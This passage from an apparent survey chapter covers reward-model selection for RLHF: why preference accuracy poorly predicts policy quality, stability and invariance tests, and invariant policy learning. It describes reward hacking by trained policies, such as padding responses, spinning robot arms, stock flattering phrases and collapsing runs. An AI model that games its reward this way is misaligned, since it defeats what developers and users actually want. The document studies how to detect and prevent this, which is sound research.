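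The second experiment predicted the brightness of the tunnel's lamp from photographs, using features from a network pretrained on other images. The 21 candidates came from training with ERM, IRM and a worst-environment objective on every non-empty subset of three environments. All three methods had high errors in the target when trained on all three environments, and they produced very similar models. Of the methods that used target labels, only the new procedure did about as well as the better of the best candidate and a model trained on the target sample alone. Simple selection sometimes did worse than the model trained on the target sample alone.

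In the third experiment, which predicted the activity of one human gene from nine others, ICP rejected every subset. The procedure therefore had to start from all 512 subsets, without causal knowledge. Unrecorded genes probably influence many of the recorded ones, and the same problem is likely in medical and social data.

In these experiments, Kostin and colleagues set the procedure's two thresholds by a rule of thumb that worked well in practice but need not meet their theorem's conditions. The labelled examples also give information about only one target. A hospital that replaced its instruments the next year would need a new sample, whereas a model chosen for its worst-case risk remains protected as long as the new instruments stay within the limit the developer planned for.

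## Why do reward models that fit preference data fail once a policy is trained on them?

Developers train a policy to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, so the reward model they select itself causes the distribution shift. By contrast, choosing one diagnostic model over another doesn't change a hospital's instruments.

### Fitting and choosing a reward model

A reward model r gives a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label for the preferred one. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that

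P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

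Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. This fit-based selection tests the models only on the kinds of responses that the pairs contain.

A reward model has two main uses. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest, which leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) repeatedly adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the initial policy.

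### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose responses vary in true quality q and length l, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. People care only about quality. Reward model A scores q + l, and reward model B scores q plus random noise of variance 1. The difference in score between two responses has a correlation of 1/√2 with the difference in quality, so each model ranks a pair correctly with probability

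1/2 + arcsin(1/√2)/π = 75%.

The models also improve quality equally in best-of-16 sampling. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning response scores about 2.50, and on average half of that is quality. Either model therefore raises quality by 1.25, compared with 1.77 for a perfect model. Model A also raises length by 1.25.

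A and B give different results once a policy is trained on them with reinforcement learning. The policy can learn to write longer responses, but it can't learn to increase random noise in the reward, because nothing about a response predicts that noise. For a given small drift from the initial policy, training on A improves quality only 71% as much as training on B, because part of the drift goes toward making responses longer.

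Larger drifts can do real damage. Suppose the policy can raise quality by at most 2, and that length is harmless up to 3 but each further unit costs half a unit of quality. Only about one response in 740 in the preference data is longer than 3, so this cost hardly affects held-out accuracy. Once the policy has raised quality as far as it can, more length has these effects under A:

| Length | True quality | Score from A |
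|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 11 | −2 | 9 |

The reward model's score keeps rising while quality falls below its starting level of 0. Length is a spurious feature here, and training the policy acts like an intervention on length.

Each candidate reward model also has its own target environment, which is the set of responses written by the policy trained on it. Labelled responses from a policy trained on reward model A would expose A's flaw, but a policy trained on reward model B would not write such responses. A fair comparison on target data therefore requires training a policy on each candidate, which takes much more work than measuring accuracy on preference data.

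### Robots that learned the wrong reward

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) calls it reward misidentification when a learned reward has a low test error but a policy trained on it performs poorly by the true reward. The researchers used three simulated robot tasks: bringing the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), bringing food to a person's mouth on a spoon (Feeding), and scratching a spot on a person's arm (Itch Scratching). They knew the true reward, so they could label 52,326 pairs of recorded attempts automatically and check the resulting policies.

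| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy a higher score than the better one (45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher), so the failures came from the reward, not from the algorithm that trained the policy.

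The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. Speed is not part of the true reward, but the two had a slight positive correlation in the training data. Spinning took speed far outside its usual range, so even a small weight on speed in the reward model produced a large score. Removing such distractor features greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in.

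Removing the features that don't matter did not help in Feeding, because the model misused one that does. Nearly all recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. A reward model built only on causes can still fail outside the range of its training data.

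Noisy labels made the policies much worse, but with two of the four kinds of noise that Tien and colleagues tried, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. They also found that rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels in the situations in the preference data, but further from it in the situations that the policies reached.

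Omitting relevant information from the reward model's input had a similar effect. In a separate Feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's input included everything relevant, but 4% of the time when that input left out the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited observations, so only the reward model needed the missing information.

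In Itch Scratching, performance improved sharply only when the model received a ready-made feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the spot. More data, a larger model, perfect labels and removing distractors were not enough.

These experiments used small networks with artificial labels. They show that a reward model can have very high held-out accuracy and still yield a useless policy, but they do not show how often this happens with language models.

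### Data that fit two goals

When a developer collects all the preferences in advance, no later comparison can correct a mistaken reward. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks to study this. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. If the agent always walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success. But a policy trained to keep the water calm can stop anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal had a misleading property, such as a usual location or colour, in 90% of training cases.

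Standard preference learning sometimes found the real goal and sometimes didn't. In a version of the water task with lava to avoid, its average return over five runs was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The average depended mostly on how many runs learned the spurious goal. This is another case of underspecification, since the random seed can decide which of two goals the policy pursues. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing more informative comparisons, though the statistical evidence for the improvement was modest.

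### Shifted prompts and shifted responses

A policy's responses change as it trains, while the prompts can stay the same, so a reward model's sensitivity to changed responses is the greater concern. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured sensitivity to changed prompts and to changed responses in a reward model that scores summaries. They translated the prompts (the texts to summarize), the responses or both from English into French, Spanish and German.

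| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, attribute the 65.7% to random word replacement, but it is the result for translated responses. LeVine and colleagues tested random word changes separately. As they changed more words, accuracy at first fell faster than the reward model's confidence, and confidence fell to match only when the text was close to nonsense. The reward model was therefore most overconfident on moderately unusual responses, which are probably what a policy produces early in training.

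This result comes from one small model, and machine translation may have blurred real differences between the summaries. Reinforcement learning also favors outputs with high scores, which translation does not, so it should find errors in the reward model that a translated test set would miss.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

How a model computes its score also affects what it learns from the same pairs. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs. An explicit reward model multiplies the language model's hidden representation of a response, its internal summary of the text, by a learned set of weights. An implicit one uses the probability that the language model itself gives to the response:

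r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the trained language model, π₀ is the model before training and β is a constant. Direct preference optimization, a popular way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model, produces implicit models.

In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of model ranked those responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had nearly always reversed the preference.

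The reason lies in what a training step changes. If the hidden representations h stay fixed, a step on one pair changes the explicit score of a new response in proportion to

h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected)).

When training raises an explicit reward model's score for a preferred response, the score of a paraphrase rises too, because the two have similar representations. An implicit reward model raises the probability of the particular words in the preferred response. Since the probabilities of all possible next words sum to one, making "yes" more likely can make "sure" less likely, even though they mean the same thing.

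Razin and colleagues found the same weakness in more realistic tests with six language models, but not under every shift:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
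| Maths | A differently worded maths set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The maths models tie on held-out pairs, so a developer who compared them only on those pairs would not see that one is close to guessing on another set of maths problems. But the implicit chat models did better than the explicit ones on maths and code, so explicit models are not better everywhere.

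Razin and colleagues tested whether implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them, as some researchers had suggested. They used a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models never produced a correct route, yet they recognized correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit models did.

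### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

The largest comparison is in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which reward models mostly pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. The researchers also used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks.

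| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from a different chat model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Deliberately trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

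The reward model with the highest benchmark score also did best in best-of-16 sampling, but the policy trained on it improved by only 0.4 points. Another reward model, which scored 23 points lower on the benchmark, improved the policy by 6.1 points.

Across all 17 models, the benchmark score and the policy's score have a correlation of about 0.7. Without the three models trained on reversed labels, it is about −0.7. The benchmark can therefore identify very bad reward models, but choosing the highest scorer among the other 14 would have given the worst policy. Much of the negative correlation comes from the models built from a different chat model, and among the nine in the first row, the benchmark score made almost no difference to the policy's score. Malik and colleagues advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own policy model, instead of using that reward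 model directly. They report each policy's best checkpoint, so their figures would not show a policy that improved and then collapsed.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out a rationale before giving a verdict. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same initial policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

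The reward models differed more in their rationales than in their verdicts. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's had a rationale that missed the real reason, such as praising bullet points in a reply that was better because of its empathy. Across all the reward models that Lai and colleagues compared, accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policy (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark), while the share of cases with both a correct verdict and a sound rationale correlated strongly with it (0.92 to 0.96). But they compared only a handful of models, and accuracy on one benchmark ranged only from about 73% to 76%, which makes a strong correlation less likely. A written rationale also may not be what determined the verdict.

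Results from benchmarks of personal preferences are similar. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations with PPO results of 0.03 and 0.14 for two existing benchmarks and 0.37 for its own. These correlations come from a comparison of just six reward models, so they are very imprecise.

In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer responses. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, response lengths were much more stable, and the policy did better on a chat benchmark and on competition mathematics. Reward models that scored higher on the original RewardBench did not necessarily produce better policies.

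Exploitable errors are one reason accuracy predicts so little. Another is that accuracy records only which of two responses scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy currently writes.

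## Can stability tests find or produce a better reward model?

Held-out accuracy is a weak guide to how well a reward model will train a policy, so researchers have looked for other ways to compare reward models. One is to test output invariance, which means checking whether a reward model ranks two responses in the same order after a change that doesn't affect which is better. Developers can apply such tests to finished reward models, or train a reward model to pass them.

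### Rewriting the benchmark

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Some are mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases and translation into Spanish and back. For code, one transformation adds the comment "# bad" to every line of both responses.

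They tested ten leading reward models, seven that output a score and three language models that pick the better response. Accuracy fell for large and small models of both types, often below the 50% that guessing would give. One reason is that some of their original accuracy on mathematics questions came from recognizing the format. In RewardBench, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%.

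The model rankings also changed. The most accurate of the seven scoring models on the original benchmark no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 transformations. A developer who chose by stability rather than by original accuracy could therefore choose a different model.

A reward model can also rank two responses correctly but become much less confident in the ranking. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each model gives to the preferred response before and after ten kinds of alteration. To test whether a drop could be due to chance, they repeatedly flipped the signs of the before-and-after differences at random and counted how often the result was as large as the real one. On chat data, only four of 26 reward models had no significant drop under any alteration. Changes to the responses did more harm than noise in the prompts, as in LeVine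 and colleagues' translation experiment.

### Testing where reward models disagree

Wu and colleagues and Zang and colleagues had to decide in advance what to alter. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, instead let the reward models determine the test cases. They rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For every two models A and B, they then searched a large pool for the pairs of responses y₁ and y₂ with the largest value of

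|[A(y₁) − A(y₂)] − [B(y₁) − B(y₂)]|.

A strong language model then judged which response in each pair was better. Ten reward models form 45 match-ups, each with ten pairs of responses, so the competition needed 450 judgements instead of the 10,000 required to judge every pair in the pool. On a sample of 200 pairs, the judge agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first and agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its disputed pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last, far below its rank on RewardBench 2, and agreed on 24.9%. Zang and colleagues' tests also favored the Gemma model over the Llama model. On chat data, the Gemma model had no significant loss, while the Llama model had significant losses under six of the ten alterations.

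These agreement rates are relative, however. When two models prefer different responses, only one of them can agree with the judge, so the ten rates average 50%. A model with 24.9% may still be right about most ordinary pairs. The method also can't find an error that all the candidates share. If they all reward padding, they will agree about padded responses, and the search will skip those pairs. Luo and colleagues did not train policies, so nobody knows whether the winner would train a better policy.

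### Comparing scores across prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, by scoring responses to many prompts and keeping those with the highest scores. This requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which ordinary benchmarks don't test. If we add 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt, the ranking within that prompt stays the same, but more of its responses pass the filter.

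In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained two versions of a small reward model, only one of which learned each prompt's average rating. They then took the 30% of responses that each version scored highest and averaged their human ratings. The version without the prompt averages ranked responses within a prompt slightly better (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%), but its top responses were rated 0.12 points less helpful on average, on a 0-to-4 scale.

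They also tried several rules for choosing among nine existing models. One rule chose the model with the highest RewardBench accuracy, another the model whose scores fell most when a response appeared under the wrong prompt, and another the model with the smallest share of its score variation between prompts. Under each rule, the chosen model's kept responses were 0.04 to 0.09 points less helpful than those of the best model. These differences are small, but they don't support using either diagnostic to select a model.

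Comparability matters less for reinforcement learning. With the usual penalty for drifting from an initial policy π₀, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A constant added to every response to prompt x multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels when we make the probabilities sum to one. *WildReward* (2026) argues that comparable scores nevertheless make training more stable, and that they let a developer reject bad responses with a single threshold for all prompts.

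### Training a reward model to be stable

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides causal training methods into those that weaken the influence of spurious attributes and those that strengthen the influence of the intended ones. The simplest way to weaken a spurious influence is to train on paraphrases. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model r on human ratings s, using a language model's paraphrase y′ of each response y, to minimize the average of

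(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

The second term penalizes any difference in score between a response and its paraphrase. They set its weight α to 10.

| RewardBench subset | Standard model, original | Standard model, transformed | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
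| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The benefit extended to transformations very different from paraphrasing. But the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate on every original subset, and on the safety subset it was also less accurate after the transformations. Using the paraphrases only as extra training examples, without the penalty, helped less.

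**Causal reward modelling** aims at a named factor. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort responses into bins by, for example, length, and minimize

preference loss + λ · Σ distance(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′).

The sum runs over all pairs of bins, and the distance compares whole distributions of scores, not just their means. If the distance is zero for every pair, a response's score is statistically independent of its bin. A "conditional" version compares the bins separately for preferred and rejected responses.

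Wang and colleagues used the resulting reward models to train policies with PPO. In one test, they added "Yes, you are right" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. A policy trained on a standard reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 93% of prompts. That share fell to 63% with the unconditional penalty and 20% with the conditional one. The user's suggestion in these prompts was correct, so the test measures how well the penalty removes a stock phrase, not whether the policy agrees with false claims.

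In another test, they edited sets of reviews so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food, and trained policies to classify reviews as positive or negative. Averaged over three concepts, and over reviews with and without the concept, the policies' accuracy was:

| Reviews | Standard reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70% | 97% | 98% |
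| IMDB | 74% | 88% | 59% |
| Amazon | 63% | 62% | 83% |

The gains are large, but no version is best in every case, and the conditional penalty made results on IMDB much worse. Wang and Veitch's analysis gives a reason to expect such differences, since which kind of independence to require depends on the causal structure of the data.

**CROME** strengthens the influence of intended attributes as well. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, create its training data in three steps:

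1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites a response to make one attribute better or worse. The original and the rewrite become a new preference pair.
3. The researchers place pairs of responses under an unrelated question and label them as ties, because neither response answers it.

For a tie, the loss is −½[ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the two scores, and it is lowest when the scores are equal. Before training, the method also discards new pairs that an ordinary reward model already ranks confidently and correctly.

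With a 9-billion-parameter model, CROME raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%. An earlier method, RRM, which also adds comparisons with responses to other prompts, reached 82.5%. CROME was also more accurate than RRM on 21 of the 23 reWordBench transformations that Srivastava and colleagues reproduced. But its relative loss of accuracy under these transformations was 19.8%, only slightly below RRM's 21.5%, so much of its advantage on rewritten text comes from its higher accuracy on the original text. In best-of-32 sampling, a language-model judge preferred CROME's choices in 45% of cases and a standard reward model's choices in 22%. The study did not use CROME for reinforcement learning.

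**Factored representations** don't require anyone to name an attribute. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's internal summary of a response into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. A separate predictor is trained to predict the human preference from the other part, while the network is trained to make that prediction impossible. One additional training term requires the two parts together to preserve the original summary, and another limits how much information the reward part keeps.

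They trained policies with PPO on mathematics and on chat. On mathematics problems from other datasets, the policy trained with their reward model answered 89.6% correctly, compared with 83.1% for a standard reward model and 88.5% for the best competing method. On chat, a language-model judge preferred the responses of the policy trained with their reward model in 55% of cases and those of the standard model's policy in 12%.

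It isn't obvious why this method should remove spurious features. If length predicts preferences in the training data, making the unused part uninformative about preferences pushes length into the part that determines the reward. Without different environments or altered responses, the training objective can't distinguish a stable predictor from an unstable one. The results are still better than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues added a stock phrase mostly to preferred responses in training, then to either response at random in testing. Their model was 1.7 points less accurate than when trained on unaltered data, while the standard model was 11.4 points less accurate. Limiting the information in the reward part may discourage such shortcuts, but it doesn't guarantee that they are removed.

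### Which attributes are irrelevant?

To make a reward model invariant to an attribute, someone usually has to decide that the attribute shouldn't matter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "true" causality in their framework means what the user believes to be true. A language model trained on the reward can also exploit attributes that nobody singled out. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty on length. Its responses became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither of these side effects occurred without the penalty, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

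CROME and factored representations partly address this problem because neither needs a list of spurious attributes. But CROME still needs a list of the relevant attributes, which a language model writes.

Some attributes are irrelevant in one response and useful in another. Quality q and length l were independent in the earlier example of two reward models, but suppose instead that good responses tend to need more words, so that q and l have a correlation of 0.6. Padding a response raises l but leaves q unchanged. The ideal reward model scores only q, but its scores are then correlated with length, so the unconditional penalty penalizes it. The most accurate scores that are independent of length are q − 0.6l, which rank only about 80% of pairs correctly. A policy trained on them could also gain reward by making responses shorter without making them better.

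Wang and colleagues' causal graph excludes this case by assuming that whatever length doesn't affect is also unrelated to length. Their conditional penalty is less strict, because it lets preferred responses be longer on average than rejected ones, but its results on IMDB show that it can also remove useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a similar loss of information in data filtering. When they subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, the responses they kept were less helpful for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Some prompts had better responses than others, and the subtraction discarded that information.

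The language model that writes the altered responses can introduce its own biases. If it uses certain phrases whenever it improves a response, the reward model can learn to reward those phrases. Srivastava and colleagues repeated their experiment using a weaker language model to write the responses, and CROME still did better than RRM on RewardBench (85.2% against 82.5%). The gains are therefore less likely to depend on one strong language model, but both models may share the same biases. *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring how an attribute affects a reward model's scores, corrects for such biases by comparing rewrites with rewrites of those rewrites. Because the language model wrote both texts, many of its biases should cancel out.

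Changing one attribute can also change others. A clearer explanation may be longer, so a pair meant to teach the reward model to prefer clarity may also teach it to prefer length. CROME addresses this by reusing the altered responses in pairs labeled as ties, where the difference in length remains but should no longer affect the score. This is sensible, but the supporting theorem assumes that relevant attributes never affect spurious ones, and here clarity affects length. The tie labels are also questionable when one response contains dangerous instructions, because these are harmful whatever the question.

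### Has a stability score led to a better policy?

The studies differ in how far they follow a reward model into use:

| Study | Test of the reward model | Test of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Accuracy on transformed pairs | Best-of-64 sampling, and a policy fine-tuned on the chosen responses |
| Zang and colleagues | Loss of confidence under alterations | Policies trained with PPO |
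| Luo and colleagues | Agreement with a judge on disputed pairs | None |
| Modrzejewski and Radzikowski | Human ratings of the responses it keeps | A preliminary fine-tuning comparison, with no difference found |
| Wang and colleagues | Link between ranking and length | Policies trained with PPO |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Accuracy on RewardBench and reWordBench | Best-of-n sampling only |
| Yang and colleagues | Accuracy, and sensitivity to length and a stock phrase | Policies trained with PPO |

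None of these studies chose a reward model by a stability score and then showed that it trained a better policy than the most accurate candidate did.

Zang and colleagues came closest to testing whether stable reward models train better policies. They took five reward models with small losses of confidence and five with large ones, and trained two policies on each, one under normal conditions and one with altered prompts and responses. The larger a reward model's loss of confidence, the less often the policy trained under altered conditions beat the one trained normally, with a rank correlation of −0.88. But they compared each policy only with the other one trained on the same reward model. A reward model that gave every response the same score would lose no confidence, and its two policies would be about equally good because neither would have learned anything. The experiment therefore shows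 that altered training conditions harm policies more when the reward model is unstable, but it doesn't show that stable reward models train better policies.

The results of Yang and colleagues don't distinguish between the two selection rules either. Their reward model was the least sensitive to length and to the stock phrase, but it also had the highest held-out accuracy on both mathematics and chat, so fit-based selection would have chosen it too.

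The paraphrase-trained model of Wu and colleagues is the most encouraging case, because the two rules give different results for it. It was less accurate than the standard model on all four original subsets, but a language-model judge preferred its outputs in up to 59% of comparisons. However, this compares only two reward models, and the same language model wrote the paraphrases and judged the outputs. Neither test used reinforcement learning, and in Malik and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n results did not reliably predict reinforcement learning results.

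More robust reward models don't always produce better policies. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) made a reward model more robust by training it on its own failures. Policies trained with the new model were about as good as those trained with the original, or slightly better.

### An audit a team could run

A team that wants to use stability should start with reward models it would otherwise be willing to use. These might be five or six models with held-out accuracies within a few points of one another, including several training runs that differ only in random seed. They should preferably come from the same model family as the policy, since this mattered a lot in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

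The team then needs about 1,000 pairs of responses, some of them written by policies it has already trained. It can paraphrase, translate, reformat and lengthen both responses in each pair, and have people check a sample to confirm that the better response is still better. The language model that writes the alterations should not have helped create the reward models' training data. The test also needs pairs in which a rewrite introduces a factual error or drops part of the answer. A reward model should score these rewrites lower, so a model that gives everything the same score would fail.

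The team has to fix the threshold before anyone sees the results. Suppose it will accept a loss of at most 3 percentage points of accuracy under any alteration. If a model ranks 40 of the 1,000 pairs correctly only before paraphrasing and 30 correctly only afterwards, its accuracy falls by 1 point. The 95% upper limit on the loss is about 2.4 points, so the model passes. With 100 pairs and the same rates, the upper limit would be over 5 points and the test would be inconclusive. Zang and colleagues reject a model only if its loss is both statistically significant and larger than the threshold. Almost every model passes under that rule when the sample is small, so it is safer to require the upper limit to be below the threshold.

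Each alteration should have its own threshold, because an average can hide a serious failure. *AgentOmnia* (2026) sets a separate minimum for each of five measures of reward-model quality, including whether the model gives the same response the same score when run again.

Passing would show that the reward model is stable under these alterations of these responses, but not that a policy trained on the model will be good. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can distinguish removing a bias from moving it to another attribute or overcorrecting it, even if we know the true quality of every response. They reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases, and none reported enough evidence to distinguish these outcomes.

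The team should therefore train policies on at least two candidates, including the most accurate and the most stable if they differ. Lamparth and colleagues recommend starting from at least two different initial policies and measuring changes in length, expressed confidence and flattery as well as correctness. If the more stable reward model produces the better policy from both starting points, the team has direct evidence for choosing it. That evidence covers only the attributes the team measured and the amount of training it tried. Longer training could still lead the policy to responses that the reward model scores incorrectly.

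## Can a policy be chosen by its stability across environments?

Developers can also test a policy itself for stability. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) work out when this helps in a contextual bandit, a simple kind of decision problem. The policy sees some features of a case, chooses one of a few actions and receives a reward, and its choice does not affect later cases. The policy must learn from records of past decisions, without experimenting.

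### A marker that changes its meaning

Saengkyongam and colleagues judge a policy π by its worst-case value:

V(π) = the smallest average reward that π earns in any environment.

One of their examples, with new variable names and numbers filled in, shows what this measures. A doctor chooses between two drugs. The records contain a trait K, such as kidney function, and a blood marker M, but not a genetic factor U that matters as much as K does:

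M = gU + noise,
reward = K + U + noise for drug 1, and −(K + U) + noise for drug 2.

K, U and the noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The number g depends on the environment, because the marker occurs with the genetic factor in some populations and without it in others.

Drug 1 is better when K + U is positive, but the doctor can't see U. Where g = 1, the best guess of U is M/2, so the best policy there gives drug 1 when K + M/2 is positive. In an environment with another value of g, this policy earns on average

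√(2/π) · (1 + g/2) / √(1 + (g² + 1)/4), where π is the number 3.14….

A policy that uses only K earns √(2/π), or 0.80, everywhere.

| g | Policy using K and M, trained at g = 1 | Policy using K only | Best policy for someone who knows g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
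| −5 | −0.44 | 0.80 | 1.12 |

Fit-based selection would choose the policy that uses both features, including the marker. It ties with the other policy at g = 0.25, and below g = −2 it does worse than always giving the same drug, which earns 0.

Saengkyongam and colleagues call a set of features invariant if, whenever the policy uses only those features, the distribution of the reward given them is the same in every environment. An invariant policy uses only the features in an invariant set. Here K alone is invariant, but no set that includes M is.

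### When the best invariant policy is the safest

Saengkyongam and colleagues choose the invariant policy with the highest total reward in the training environments. They prove that in every environment, including new ones, this policy does at least as well as always choosing the same action. They assume that environments can change the features and the hidden variables but not how these and the action produce the reward, that at least one invariant set exists, and that every environment covers the same range of feature values.

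For this policy to have the highest worst-case value of all policies, they need two more assumptions:

- Every hidden variable affects the reward directly.
- Every environment has a partner in the set where the recorded features have the same distribution, but the unstable ones carry no information about the hidden variables.

The partner environments serve the same purpose as in Christiansen and colleagues' argument about prediction. The partner of g = 1 is an environment where M varies just as much but is pure noise. A policy that uses M in that environment in effect chooses partly at random, and the one in the table would earn 0.65. The K-only policy still earns 0.80, because K and its relationship to the reward are unchanged. Therefore, no policy can have a worst case above 0.80.

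Without such partners, ignoring the marker can be a mistake. If g always stays between 0.5 and 1, the policy that uses both features earns at least 0.87 everywhere. The assumption about hidden variables rules out a different problem, in which two separate feature sets are each invariant but their union is not. The set that performs better in training might then perform worse than the other in the target.

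### When nothing relevant is hidden

Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that invariance adds nothing if the recorded features account for every effect of the environment on the reward. In that case, a developer can get a worst-case optimal policy by pooling the data, using all the features and choosing the action with the highest expected reward.

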